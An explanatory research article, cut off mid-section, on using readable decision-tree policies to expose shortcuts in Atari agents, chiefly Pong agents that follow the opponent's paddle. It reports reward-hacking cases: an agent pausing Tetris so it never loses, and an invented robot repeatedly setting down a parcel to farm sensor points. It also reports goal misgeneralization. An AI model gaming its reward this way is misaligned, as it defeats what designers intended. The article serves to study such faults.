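# Interpretable policies that reveal shortcuts and wrong goals in game-playing agents

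## Background: policies, shortcuts and wrong goals

An interpretable policy is a rule for choosing actions that a person can read and follow. Researchers extract such rules from game-playing programs, or build programs around them, partly because a readable rule can reveal that a program scores well for reasons its designer never intended. The best-known case is a program that plays Pong by following the opponent's paddle and largely ignoring the ball. Researchers have also found related failures without a readable rule. In the game CoinRun, for example, a program runs to the end of the level instead of to the coin.

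### Agents, rewards and episodes

These programs are reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a number called the reward, and training shifts its behaviour towards whatever earned more reward. In the Atari 2600 version of Pong, a table-tennis video game, the agent observes the game at each step, then moves its paddle up, moves it down or leaves it where it is. It earns +1 when it wins a point, −1 when it loses one, and 0 otherwise. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, which in Pong is a game that lasts until one side has 21 points. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes.

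Training tries to raise the policy's expected return. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define it in the standard way, which for a single game comes to

V(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

Here π is the policy, sₜ and aₜ are the state of the game and the action at step t, R is the reward function, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less. The formula includes the agent's actions and rewards, but not the reasons for its actions.

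Many Atari agents are pixel agents, in which a neural network acts directly on screen images. An object-centric agent instead receives a list of objects and their properties, such as the coordinates of the ball and paddle. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) get these lists from OCAtari, software that reads object positions from the console's memory. Their agents therefore don't need to recognise objects in images, but a robot with a camera would.

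Raw scores mean little across games, since a Pong score cannot exceed 21 and other games run into the thousands. Papers therefore often give a human-normalized score:

100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

A normalized score of 0 means an agent plays no better than random button-pressing, and 100 means it matches the human reference. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained a pixel agent that averaged 16.4 in Pong, against −20.7 for random play and 14.6 for the human reference. Its normalized score is 100 × 37.1 / 35.3, or about 105. This score depends heavily on which humans provide the reference. The volunteers who played Pong for *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) averaged −13.7, and the same agent would score about 530 against that reference.

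### Shortcut, goal misgeneralization and reward misspecification

The literature often conflates different faults, and an invented example helps to separate them. A company trains a robot to carry parcels to the right flat in an apartment block. The robot earns a point for each parcel that reaches its addressee, and the designers expect it to match the number on the label with the number on the door. In the training building, tenants who expect a parcel switch on the light above their door, and the robot learns to stop at the lit door. In a building without such lights, it rolls up and down the corridor and delivers nothing. The robot has learned a shortcut, which means it relies on a cue that accompanies success in training but that the designers did not intend it to use.

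Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. For example, the robot could be trained with the same reward in a building where every addressee lives in the last flat on the corridor. After training, the company moves it to a block where the addressee lives halfway along. The robot still takes the lift and steers round a pram, but it passes the right door and leaves the parcel in front of the last flat.

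The fault can also lie in the reward. Suppose a sensor at each door counts the parcels that the robot sets down there, and the designers give the robot a point for each count. The robot learns to put the parcel down at the correct door, lift it, and put it down again for the rest of the day. This is reward misspecification, in which the reward itself encourages behaviour the designers did not want. The behaviour appears in the training building and earns an excellent score.

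*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging test conditions. One of its examples is a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The network had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to combine that with the hospital's pneumonia rate.

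Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the term goal misgeneralization when an agent earns little of the intended reward R in a changed environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward R′. They count an agent as acting capably if its path through the environment is more probable under a mixture of goal-directed agents than under a mixture of arbitrary, unoptimized policies. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add that the agent must also be capable of carrying out the intended goal in the new setting. Neither definition requires the network to store a goal internally, and Shah and colleagues explicitly define a goal as a task that the behaviour can be viewed as solving.

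The main example shows the difference between losing a skill and using it for the wrong goal. An agent in a 3D world earns reward for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order, which an expert partner demonstrates during training. When the researchers flip the agent's view upside down, it gets stuck near the top of the map. When they replace the expert with a partner that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully follows that partner past the obstacles and is penalized repeatedly. Only the behaviour with the bad partner counts as goal misgeneralization, and it does more damage than getting stuck.

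Reward misspecification is a gap between the reward that designers write down and the outcome they want. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), it occurs whenever the written reward does not preserve the true objective's order of preference. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses the term reward hacking only for the next step, in which an agent exploits the flaw to gain high reward. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) deliberately built nine flawed rewards. Some gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some used a different measure of the same thing, and one measured the right thing in too small an area. In a traffic simulation, they rewarded high average speed instead of short commutes. Small neural networks let a car merge onto the highway, but larger ones stopped it on the ramp, which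 kept the highway traffic fast and left the car's passengers stranded. The flawed rewards did not always do harm, since the true reward fell in only five of the nine cases.

These terms overlap, and researchers define them differently. Geirhos and colleagues count reward hacking as a kind of shortcut, and give the example of a program that learned to pause Tetris so that it would never lose. In *HackAtari*, Delfosse and colleagues treat goal misgeneralization as the name for shortcut learning in deep reinforcement learning. Abdel Sadek and colleagues see a difference of emphasis, in that goal misgeneralization concerns shortcut reward functions rather than shortcut policies. It seems most useful to call the cue a "shortcut", competent behaviour towards the wrong end "goal misgeneralization", and a fault in the reward "reward misspecification". One agent can then show more than one of these.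 For example, the robot that heads for the last flat also relies on position in the corridor as a cue.

The labels matter because the problems need different remedies. A better reward would stop the robot that keeps putting its parcel down, but it wouldn't fix the robot that heads for the last flat, because that robot's reward was already correct.

### Why the training score cannot separate two policies

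If the addressee always lives in the last flat of a building, a robot that heads for the addressee behaves the same there as one that heads for the last flat. From the same starting point, both make the same first move, reach the same next state, and continue to match until the episode ends. More generally, if π₁(s) = π₂(s) for every state s that comes up in training, the two policies produce the same episodes with the same probabilities, and V(π₁) = V(π₂). Longer training runs and new test episodes from the same building don't help distinguish them.

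Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate this with a toy task in which a small network has to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve the task: judge by shape, count white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by location. All three also work on new images with the same layout, so testing on such images can't show which rule the network uses. When the researchers moved the shapes, the network did no better than random guessing, which showed that it had been using location.

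According to Shah and colleagues, which of the equally good rules a network learns depends on its inductive biases (its built-in leaning towards some solutions over others) and on chance, such as the random numbers that training starts from. Langosco and colleagues expect a network to learn a substitute goal instead of the intended one when the substitute uses simpler features or brings reward more often along the way.

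The problem can arise even when two policies do not act exactly alike. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level of a game "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is optimal for the substitute goal is also optimal for the true one. Such a level gives no training signal against the wrong goal. Suppose that a fraction α of the training levels do distinguish the two goals, and that returns lie between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the substitute goal everywhere then loses at most α on average. Real training stops short of the optimum, within a margin ε. If α is no larger than ε, the wrong policy falls inside the margin and training may settle on it. If one delivery in 200 distinguishes the goals, for instance, the robot that always goes to the last flat loses at most 0.005 on average. The theorem establishes that this can happen, but not how often.

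One way to tell the candidate rules apart is to change the situation so that they disagree. Researchers test what an agent relies on with a modified game, a version of the training game with one element changed. The standard Atari games come without such variations, so in *HackAtari* Delfosse and colleagues create them by overwriting values in the console's memory, such as those that set the colours of the cars in the road-crossing game Freeway. But a tester has to guess which element to change. Reading the policy might suggest one, because "go to the addressee" and "go to the last flat" are visibly different rules even though they earn the same score in training.

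### What makes a policy readable

A readable policy needs named inputs and a structure that a person can trace. The inputs are concepts, which are named quantities that a person understands, such as the ball's height or the distance between two paddles. The concept vocabulary is the full list of concepts that a policy may use. The structure is usually a decision tree, in which a chain of yes-or-no tests leads to an action. A hypothetical tree for Pong moves the paddle up if the ball is more than four pixels above it, moves it down if the ball is more than four pixels below it, and otherwise keeps it still. A person can measure the distances in a screenshot, work out which action this policy will take, and object if that action seems wrong.

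An importance map is much less informative. It is a heat map of the screen in which the brightest pixels are those that most influence the agent's choice. For the parcel robot, a map might highlight both the door light and the door number. The same map could come from a robot that stops at lit doors and glances at the number, or from one that reads the numbers and uses the light to see them. To find and correct a fault, someone needs to know how the policy uses the highlighted pixels, which, as Kohler and colleagues argue, the map does not show.

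One of the two main ways to make a policy readable is to build it on a concept bottleneck, a design in which every decision must pass through a layer of concepts. In SCoBots, the agents built by Delfosse and colleagues, one module turns the screen into a list of objects, a fixed set of functions computes relations such as distance and speed, and an action selector works from those quantities alone. Designers can then prune a concept, which means removing it so that the policy cannot use it. Colour, for example, is useless in Pong but separates the vulnerable ghosts from the dangerous ones in MsPacman, so a designer might prune it only in Pong.

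The other route is distillation, which trains a simpler policy, such as a tree, to imitate a neural network's actions. The best-known procedure is VIPER, introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018). In the first round, the network plays and the algorithm fits a tree to its actions. In later rounds, the tree plays, and the network supplies the action it would have taken in each state the tree visits. The algorithm adds these examples to all the earlier ones and refits the tree. This corrects the tree in states that the network would have avoided but an imperfect copy reaches, where correction is most needed. VIPER also samples some states more often than others, with a weight equal to the value of the state under the network's policy minus the value of the worst available action. The states where a mistake could lose the most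 value therefore have the most influence on the fit. After a set number of rounds, the algorithm keeps the best tree.

Researchers often combine the two routes. A bottleneck alone makes the inputs readable, but if a neural network selects the action, the step from concepts to action stays opaque. Delfosse and colleagues therefore train a small network on the concepts, then use VIPER to distil it into a tree.

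A tree can still be too big to read. Bastani and colleagues obtained trees of under 1,000 nodes that played Pong perfectly from object positions. That was small enough for their purpose, which was to prove properties of the policy by computer, but a person would struggle to read a tree of that size. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. With 64 nodes, the trees of Kohler and colleagues matched or beat their neural networks on six of eight Atari games. Much of this performance depended on letting the trees test the difference between two quantities, such as a player's current position minus its previous one. Without such tests, no tree came close to the networks' scores, even with many nodes.

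The problem with the training score also arises in distillation. A tree may agree with the network on every state in its data and still use a different cue, because the fitting procedure only checks agreement on those states. A fault found by reading the tree may therefore be absent from the network. To show that the network shares it, researchers have to run the network itself in a modified game.

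## Pong: an agent that follows the opponent's paddle

Delfosse and colleagues discovered the fault in Pong by reading the decision tree of one of their SCoBots (Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents). The agent chose its move by comparing the height of its own paddle with that of the opponent's. When they hid the opponent, both the SCoBots and pixel agents fell to the level of random play. The researchers used the tree to form a suspicion and the altered game to test it, and each step needs to be checked separately.

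### From the screen to a move

A SCoBot reaches its decision in stages:

screen → objects → relations → action

Object extraction turns the last few frames into a list of objects. In Pong, the list includes the two paddles and the ball, and each entry gives the object's class, current and previous position, width and height, main colour and orientation. Delfosse and colleagues assumed that a trained vision model could extract the objects, but they took the lists from OCAtari so that their experiments would test the agent's decisions rather than its object recognition.

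A fixed set of functions then computes relations between the objects, including the straight-line, horizontal and vertical distances between two objects, speed, velocity, and the point on one object's path that lies closest to another object. For example, if the agent's paddle is at height 60 and the opponent's is at 87, their vertical distance is 27. The functions are general enough to serve many games, and a person can restrict which objects they apply to. Without a restriction, the concept vocabulary includes the distance between the two paddles as well as the distance between the paddle and the ball, even if nobody thought it would be useful.

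The action selector receives all these numbers as a single list. Delfosse and colleagues start with a small neural network, with two hidden layers of 64 units, as the selector. They train it with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that makes successful actions more likely but limits how far each update can change the policy. They start with a network because gradual adjustment works well on networks but badly on trees.

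They then distil the network into a tree with VIPER, although one version of the paper names a 2021 rule-extraction method instead. To motivate this step, they cite a proof that networks of this type are equivalent to decision trees. But the distilled tree only imitates the network, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the two are equivalent.

### Scores that gave no warning

Delfosse and colleagues trained SCoBots and pixel agents on nine Atari games: Asterix, Bowling, Boxing, Freeway, Kangaroo, Pong, Seaquest, Skiing and Tennis. They trained each type of agent three times per game, for 20 million frames each time, using a different random seed (the starting point for the random numbers). They tested the best version from each run on 20 new episodes, for a total of 60 per game and agent type. A quarter of the time, at random, the game repeated the agent's previous action instead of using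 the one it chose, which makes it hard to win by memorizing a fixed sequence of moves.

| Player | Average Pong score | Human-normalized score |
|---|---|---|
| SCoBots, full concept vocabulary | 17.2 | 107 |
| SCoBots, opponent pruned | 17.5 | 108 |
| Pixel agents | 16.4 | 105 |
| Human reference | 14.6 | 100 |
| Random play | −20.7 | 0 |

The three kinds of agent differ little in score, given that each average varied by between 1.5 and 1.9 points. Someone who saw only these numbers would conclude that all three had learned to play Pong. The repaired agent in the second row cannot follow the opponent's paddle, yet it scores almost the same as the faulty agent.

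### A branch that compares two paddles

Delfosse and colleagues followed the tree's path of tests for a single moment in Skiing and found that the agent steered right because the left flag was more than 15 pixels away, which is a sensible reason. In Pong, the path tested the vertical distance between the two paddles. They concluded that the agent was ignoring the ball's position, "at least to a certain degree". They were right to qualify this, because a path includes only the tests that apply at one moment, and other branches of the tree may test the ball.

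The comparison is useful because the opponent's paddle follows the ball. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes the simple rule that controls it: the paddle moves up if the ball is above it and down if the ball is below. It follows this rule with a small delay, even while the ball is flying towards the agent and the opponent cannot hit it, so the paddle's height is a slightly late copy of the ball's height.

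Delfosse and colleagues measured how closely the height of the opponent's paddle follows the height of the ball. They let an agent press random buttons for 100,000 frames and recorded both heights every ten frames, which gave about 10,000 pairs. The Pearson coefficient, which measures how closely the pairs fit a straight line, was 99.6%. The Spearman coefficient, which does the same for the rank order of the heights, was 99.5%. The Kendall coefficient was 96.4%. Ignoring ties, this means that if you pick two recorded moments at random, the paddle is higher at the moment when the ball is higher about 98% of the time.

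A rough calculation suggests that an agent could return the great majority of balls by guessing the ball's height from the opponent's paddle and centring its own paddle there, without using the ball's position. The Pearson correlation of 0.996 between the two heights leaves 1 − 0.996², or about 0.008, of the variation in the ball's height unexplained. The typical error of the guess, as a fraction of the standard deviation of the ball's height, is the square root of that, or about 9%. If the ball spreads evenly over the 156 pixels of the court, the standard deviation is 156/√12, or about 45 pixels, so the typical error is about 4 pixels. The agent's paddle is 16 pixels high, so it would cover 8 pixels on either side of the guess.

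The correlation comes from random play, but the opponent's paddle is probably almost as useful a cue when a trained agent plays. A trained agent wins points by sending the ball where the opponent cannot reach it, so the ball and the opponent's paddle must be at different heights at those moments. But the ball is then on the opponent's side, where the agent has nothing to catch. When the ball flies towards the agent during a rally, the opponent has just hit it, so the ball and the opponent's paddle start out level.

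However, returning the ball isn't enough to win. According to Delfosse and colleagues, the opponent easily catches flat shots, and a winning shot usually requires hitting the ball with the outer three pixels at either end of the paddle. A typical error of 4 pixels is larger than that target. An agent that wins by 17 points probably does more than copy the opponent's height. It might correct for the opponent's delay, which is regular enough to predict, or it might also use the ball.

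### Two rules that agree until the opponent stops

A toy example shows how a rule that follows the ball and a rule that follows the opponent's paddle can be mistaken for each other. The ball rule moves the agent's paddle up if the ball is more than four pixels above it, down if the ball is more than four pixels below it, and otherwise keeps it still. The paddle rule is the same, but uses the height of the opponent's paddle instead of the ball's. The table gives invented heights in pixels from the bottom of the court.

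| Situation | Ball | Opponent | Agent | Ball rule | Paddle rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal play, ball rising | 90 | 87 | 60 | Up | Up |
| Normal play, agent nearly level | 90 | 87 | 89 | Stay | Stay |
| Opponent still, steep shot | 90 | 40 | 60 | Up | Down |
| Opponent still, flat shot | 42 | 40 | 60 | Down | Down |

In both rows showing normal play, the two rules give the same move. In the third row, the opponent has hit the ball at height 40 and stopped there, while the ball climbs towards the far side. The ball rule moves the agent up to meet the ball, but the paddle rule moves it down to 40, so the ball passes far above its paddle.

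In the last row, the opponent returns the ball flat and then stops, so the ball arrives at about the height where the opponent stands, and the agent catches it by following the opponent's paddle. In the experiments, an agent that follows this rule should therefore do badly against an opponent that freezes, but it need not miss every ball.

### Hiding the opponent, then freezing it

Delfosse and colleagues first tested their interpretation with NoEnemy, a modified game in which the opponent plays as usual but is invisible. They ran SCoBots and pixel agents that had trained on the normal game, without training them further. The human-normalized scores of both fell to the level of random policies, as did those of a Deep Q-Network (DQN), a pixel agent that learns by estimating how much reward each action will bring. A SCoBot without the opponent in its vocabulary could still play this version,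 so the game was still winnable.

A second modified game, LazyEnemy, keeps the opponent visible but freezes it from when it returns the ball until the agent hits the ball back. The game does this by overwriting the opponent's position in memory. In *HackAtari*, Delfosse and colleagues trained pixel agents with PPO on normal Pong for 10 million frames and then tested them against the frozen opponent. The agents' average score dropped from 16.0 to −12.6. Agents trained against the frozen opponent from the start reached 18.1, so a pixel agent can learn to beat it.

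Blüml and colleagues later repeated the test with agents trained with six different algorithms. Most of the agents came from public collections, and all had trained for 200 million frames. The scores are averages of the middle half of the results, which reduces the influence of unusually good or bad episodes.

| Training algorithm | Normal Pong | Opponent frozen after its return |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
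| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

Five of the six went from winning to losing heavily. C51, i-DQN and M-DQN are variants of DQN, so these aren't five independent designs, but PPO works differently and failed in the same way. The PPO agents had twenty times as much training as those in *HackAtari* and did no better.

IMPALA is the exception, as its score fell only from 9 to 6, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. Its agents were weaker in normal Pong, but that alone can't explain the small drop, because C51 was weaker still and dropped by 18 points. IMPALA uses a more complex network than the others and collects its training data from many copies of the game at once. Blüml and colleagues suggest that its training method explains its robustness across games, but they didn't separate the effect of the method from that of the network.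 Learning from pixels therefore doesn't always make agents this dependent on the opponent.

Blüml and colleagues describe the result for the SCoBots in words. They say that both deep and symbolic agents (those that work on named objects) rely on the opponent's position, and that hiding the opponent or changing its behaviour lowers performance.

The agents must still be returning some balls against a frozen opponent, so *HackAtari* goes too far when it describes them as incapable of catching the ball once the opponent disappears or changes its behaviour. Games run to 21 points, so an agent that loses by an average of 12.6 still wins about eight points per game, while random play against the same opponent wins about one. The toy example predicts these returns for flat shots, but they would also happen if the agents responded partly to the ball.

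In *HackAtari*, people who had practised on normal Pong averaged −13.7 in that game and −12.2 against the frozen opponent. The pixel agent's −12.6 against the frozen opponent is about as good as the human average, so that score would mean little by itself. The evidence of a shortcut is that the agent's score fell by almost 29 points when the opponent was frozen, while the human average did not fall. The human sample was small, with as few as three people per game. In the larger study by Blüml and colleagues, with at least eight people per game, participants again did better against the frozen opponent than in normal Pong.

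### What the importance maps had shown

The pixel agents had looked sound before these tests. Delfosse and colleagues had made importance maps for them, which highlighted the ball and both paddles. A viewer would naturally assume that the agent watches the ball, moves its own paddle to meet it, and watches the opponent to aim past it.

The same three bright spots are also consistent with a very different policy. The agent could estimate the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, compare that with the height of its own paddle, and use the ball itself only to tell its direction. The map cannot show which policy the agent uses. A tree that tests the vertical distance between the two paddles makes that comparison explicit, so a person can ask why the distance should matter.

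Delfosse and colleagues conclude that the NoEnemy results raise doubts about whether importance maps faithfully represent what an agent does and whether they are detailed enough. The second criticism is better supported, because the maps had highlighted the opponent's paddle and the tests confirmed that it mattered a great deal. The mistake was in how people interpreted the highlight. TU Darmstadt's web page on this research, *Current RL agents consistently learn shortcuts*, summarizes the lesson as "Heatmaps are not enough". The maps also mark the ball as important, which, if accurate, is a reason not to claim that the pixel agents ignore it.

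An earlier study, *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), examined a Pong agent that won over 95% of the time. The agent seemed to lure the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then shoot at the top. Importance maps cast doubt on this explanation because they showed the agent attending to little besides its own paddle, "not even the ball".

The 2017 study came close to the later discovery. It noted that a strong agent might not be watching the ball, but attributed this to the game's determinism. If the game always responds to the same moves in the same way, an agent can win with a learned routine and needs to watch very little. The study doesn't mention the opponent's paddle as a cue, so it doesn't contradict Delfosse and colleagues, who describe the reliance on the opponent as previously unknown. The two groups may also have seen different strategies. The game randomly repeated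 actions in the later experiments, which would make a routine hard to carry out. An agent that keeps checking the opponent's paddle can still correct its position after an unwanted move.

### From the tree to the networks

The discovery involves three policies. The first is the tree, which contains the branch that people read. The second is the small network used to train the tree, whose inputs are the same named quantities the tree uses. The third is the pixel agent, which was trained separately on images and was not used to make the tree.

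The teacher may not follow the opponent's paddle even though the tree does, because the paddle and the ball are at almost the same height and the tree could use either to predict the teacher's moves. Suppose the teacher really follows the ball rule from the toy example, and the opponent lags three pixels below a rising ball. The paddle rule then gives a different move only if the ball is between four and seven pixels above the agent's paddle, or between one and four pixels below it. In every other state, a test on the opponent's position reproduces the teacher's move as well as a test on the ball's.

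The fitting algorithm can use only those few states to decide. VIPER also gives most weight to states in which a wrong move would do serious harm, and a gap of a few pixels matters little unless the ball is about to arrive. A slightly different sample of games could therefore produce a tree that tests the ball and is almost as accurate. But a good player keeps its paddle close to the ball's height, so such states may be common in the data. In that case, the tree's use of the opponent's paddle would be real evidence about the teacher.

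One simple way to find out is to fit the tree again on several fresh samples and count how often the paddle comparison appears. Another is to fit a tree without access to the opponent and see how well it imitates the teacher. If it did just as well, the original branch would be weak evidence about what the teacher uses. The most direct check is to run the teacher in the modified games. Delfosse and colleagues report that SCoBots failed on NoEnemy, but they don't specify whether their SCoBots scores come from the tree or its teacher, so the result shows only that at least one of them depends on the opponent.

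NoEnemy also has a complication specific to agents with named inputs. When the opponent disappears, the software must still supply values for its position. If it supplies zeros, a tree that compares the paddles acts as if the opponent were at the edge of the screen, and moves there. A collapse in the score still shows that the policy uses the opponent's position, because a policy that ignored those values would play the same. But the size of the collapse depends partly on the values supplied. LazyEnemy avoids this problem because the opponent always has a real position.

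For the pixel agent, the tree supplies only an idea of what to test, and the evidence has to come from the modified games. One objection to NoEnemy is that a network that saw two paddles in every training frame might behave erratically when one is missing, even if the paddle played no special part in its decisions. Removing the score display might also disrupt the agent's play, but that wouldn't show that the agent had been using the score to choose its moves.

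Much of this objection doesn't apply to LazyEnemy. Every frame contains the usual objects in their usual colours, and *HackAtari* notes that changes of this kind don't shift pixel values. The arrangement is still unusual, because in training the opponent didn't stand still at the bottom while the ball flew past the top. But that wouldn't affect an agent that ignored the opponent's paddle. A fall of more than 30 points is hard to explain unless the agent's moves depend on where the opponent is.

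Part of the drop could also come from unfamiliar shots. An opponent that stands still while the ball is away starts its next move from a worse position. It may reach the ball later and hit it with the end of its paddle, and the agent may then face steeper shots than it ever saw in training. Agents trained on LazyEnemy succeed, so the shots can be returned, but an agent trained on normal Pong may not have learned how. The lower score also doesn't establish exactly how the agent uses the opponent. The agent might match the opponent's height or use the opponent's movement to predict where the ball will go.

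Other modified games could separate these possibilities. *JAXtari* (2026), a set of Atari-style games designed for easy modification, includes a version of Pong that moves the opponent sideways and another that makes its movement random. The sideways shift changes the image but leaves the opponent's height as informative as before. An agent that relies on the height alone should keep winning against the shifted opponent and lose to the random one. If an agent lost to both, unfamiliar images would become a more plausible explanation. An experimenter could also take frames from normal games, move only the opponent's paddle, and record whether the agent's chosen action follows it. The ball's path would stay the same, so steeper shots could not explain the result.

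There seems to be good evidence that most of the tested pixel agents depend heavily on the opponent's paddle. It is a reasonable guess that they follow it in the way the tree's branch describes, since all of them could have learned that correlation. The tests cannot establish the common claim that an agent watches the opponent "instead of" the ball.

### Does a flickering ball explain it?

Even if the opponent's paddle height closely matches the ball's, an agent could still use the ball's height directly. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the agent follows the paddle instead because the ball can flicker on the screen, which makes the paddle more reliable to track.

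This explanation is plausible for a pixel agent. If the ball is missing from some frames, the agent has to infer its position from other frames or another object, and the opponent's paddle is always there. The explanation is less convincing for the SCoBots, the agents it was proposed for. Their object lists came from the console's memory, which can still hold the ball's position when the ball briefly disappears from the screen. The explanation works only if the flicker also affects the lists, for example because the software leaves out an object when the console doesn't draw it. Delfosse and colleagues don't show that it does.

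The repaired SCoBot is further evidence against the explanation. It has no information about the opponent and must rely on the ball, yet it scored 17.5, slightly more than the version with the full vocabulary. If flicker affects the ball's position in the list, the effect is too small to hurt the score.

The choice may not need a special cause. In normal play, following the opponent's paddle earns almost the same reward as following the ball, so small differences could decide which cue an agent learns to use. The paddle might be slightly easier to use because it cannot move as abruptly as the ball, or the random numbers at the start of training might favour it. Chance alone would not explain the pixel agents well, because five of the six algorithms produced agents that depended on the opponent. Repeating the training with a ball that never flickers, on the screen or in the lists, would directly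 test whether the flicker affects the choice.

### A shortcut, or a wrong goal?

Delfosse and colleagues call the fault "goal misalignment" in their paper but "hidden Shortcut Reinforcement Learning" on their conference slides. Both labels fit the paper's wording, because it treats shortcut learning as the umbrella term. The paper defines goal misalignment much as others define goal misgeneralization, and *HackAtari* places the fault next to the CoinRun case.

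The reward is correct because it is given for winning points, as the designers intended, and an agent that uses the ball gets just as much of it. Following the opponent's paddle is clearly a shortcut. Whether the agents also have a wrong goal depends on what they do when the paddle is no longer a reliable cue.

Under the definition of Langosco and colleagues, the agent would have to keep acting capably in the modified game while appearing to optimize some other reward R′. The natural candidate is a reward for staying level with the opponent:

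R′ = −|height of the agent's paddle − height of the opponent's paddle|

NoEnemy provides no evidence of this. The agents' play fell to the level of random policies. This looks like a loss of skill, as when the coloured-sphere agent got stuck because its view was upside down.

LazyEnemy is a better case for the wrong-goal reading. The opponent is visible, and an agent could accurately line up its paddle with the opponent's while missing the ball, much like the sphere agent following its bad partner. But the low scores don't show that this happened, because an agent that moved its paddle erratically would lose just as badly.

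The label is harder to apply under Shah and colleagues' added condition that the agent must also be capable of the intended task in the new setting. The sphere agent could travel to any sphere, and its only error was which one it chose to visit. A Pong agent that has learned to find the ball only through the opponent lacks part of the skill it needs to return a shot from a frozen opponent. It may still be trying to return the ball, in the sense that its moves would succeed if the opponent were where it usually is. On this reading, the agent has the right goal but a bad way of locating the ball.

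"Shortcut" is therefore the safer description, though a recording of both paddles during a LazyEnemy game could change that. If the recording showed the agent holding its paddle level with the opponent's frozen one while steep shots went past, the agent's behavior would fit the definition of Langosco and colleagues. The remaining disagreement would be about whether the agent could have returned those shots.

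## Repairing the Pong agent: removing a concept, editing a rule, adding a reward

The designer wants an agent that plays the ball, whatever the fault is called. Researchers have tried three repairs on agents with named inputs. Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the concept vocabulary and retrained the agent. Kohler and colleagues changed one line of a finished policy. Delfosse and colleagues also gave an agent extra reward for keeping its paddle level with the ball, although they mainly wanted to speed up learning.

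A good score in normal Pong is weak evidence that any of these repairs worked, because the faulty agents scored well too. It shows only that the repair did no harm. Evidence that the agent no longer relies on the opponent has to come from the agent's design, or from a modified game in which the opponent's paddle is a bad cue.

### Removing the opponent and training again

A designer can prune a SCoBot by deleting an object, deleting a property such as colour, stopping a relation from applying to a particular pair of objects, or removing actions. For Pong, Delfosse and colleagues deleted the opponent as an object, which also removed every distance that involved it. They then trained a new network on the shorter list and distilled it into a new tree.

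Pruning barely changed the average score in normal Pong, from 17.2 to 17.5. The repaired agent could also play NoEnemy, the version with an invisible opponent, where the original SCoBots had failed.

The NoEnemy test mainly confirms that no trace of the opponent remained in the repaired agent's inputs. The agent receives no information about the opponent, so hiding the opponent leaves its inputs unchanged and its score should stay the same. LazyEnemy is a harder test because the agent may face unfamiliar steep shots. The best evidence for this repair is its design, since a policy cannot depend on a quantity it never receives.

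Removing a concept requires training the agent again. On a single graphics card, the pruned agent trained in 5 hours 42 minutes, compared with 7 hours 41 minutes for the full vocabulary and almost 11 hours for the pixel agent. Delfosse and colleagues also pruned colour, orientation, speed and several other concepts from the same agent, so removing the opponent doesn't account for all the time saved. Retraining is now much faster for simple games. With *JAXtari*, an object-centric agent can train for 100 million steps in under 17 minutes on one A100, a much more powerful card.

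The designer must also know that the agent does not need the concept. The opponent's position could help the agent aim, since a player who sees the opponent at the top can shoot at the bottom. Delfosse and colleagues found that an agent can win without this information by hitting steep shots, which this opponent rarely reaches. The repaired agent already beats it by 17.5 points out of a possible 21, so better aim could add at most 3.5 points per game. Aiming might matter much more against an opponent that anticipated steep shots.

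Their results for Boxing suggest that pruning the wrong concepts can lower an agent's score considerably. They pruned previous positions, speed and velocity, which left the agent with no measure of how anything was moving. Its average score was 69.0, compared with 97.1 for the agent with the full vocabulary. An agent that cannot tell whether its opponent is approaching or retreating has an obvious handicap, but they changed several concepts at once, so the results don't establish which one mattered.

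### How a pruned cue can come back

The Pong tree compared the heights of the two paddles, so a designer could remove the vertical distance between them as a concept, an example Delfosse and colleagues give. But a neural network can still recover the distance by subtracting one height from the other if both heights stay in the vocabulary.

Another of their experiments suggests that networks readily do this. When they removed all relations and left only the objects' properties, the scores of agents with a neural action selector fell significantly in only one of nine games. The scores of agents with a tree fell in six, because a tree cannot subtract. But even a tree could still test the opponent's height, which takes no subtraction. Pruning the opponent's current height wouldn't be enough either, because SCoBots also receive each object's previous position, and a paddle moves only a few pixels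 between its previous and current positions.

Deleting the whole object closes these routes, but another object may provide the same information. In Pong, that object is the ball, which the designer wants the agent to use. But if the parcel robot's designers prune the light above each door, the robot may learn another shortcut and stop at doors that are ajar, because tenants who expect a parcel often leave them open. The delivery score would again look fine, so someone would have to read and test the new policy too.

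### Changing one line of a program

Kohler and colleagues avoid retraining by editing the policy directly. Their method, INTERPRETER, turns a trained network into a short Python program. It first discards quantities that never change. In Pong, the current and previous positions of the ball and two paddles make 12 coordinates, but the paddles never move sideways, so 8 remain. INTERPRETER then adds the difference between every pair of these, which gives 28 more quantities.

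The next step is a distillation loop like VIPER's, which runs for ten rounds of 10,000 steps each and limits the number of leaves in the tree.

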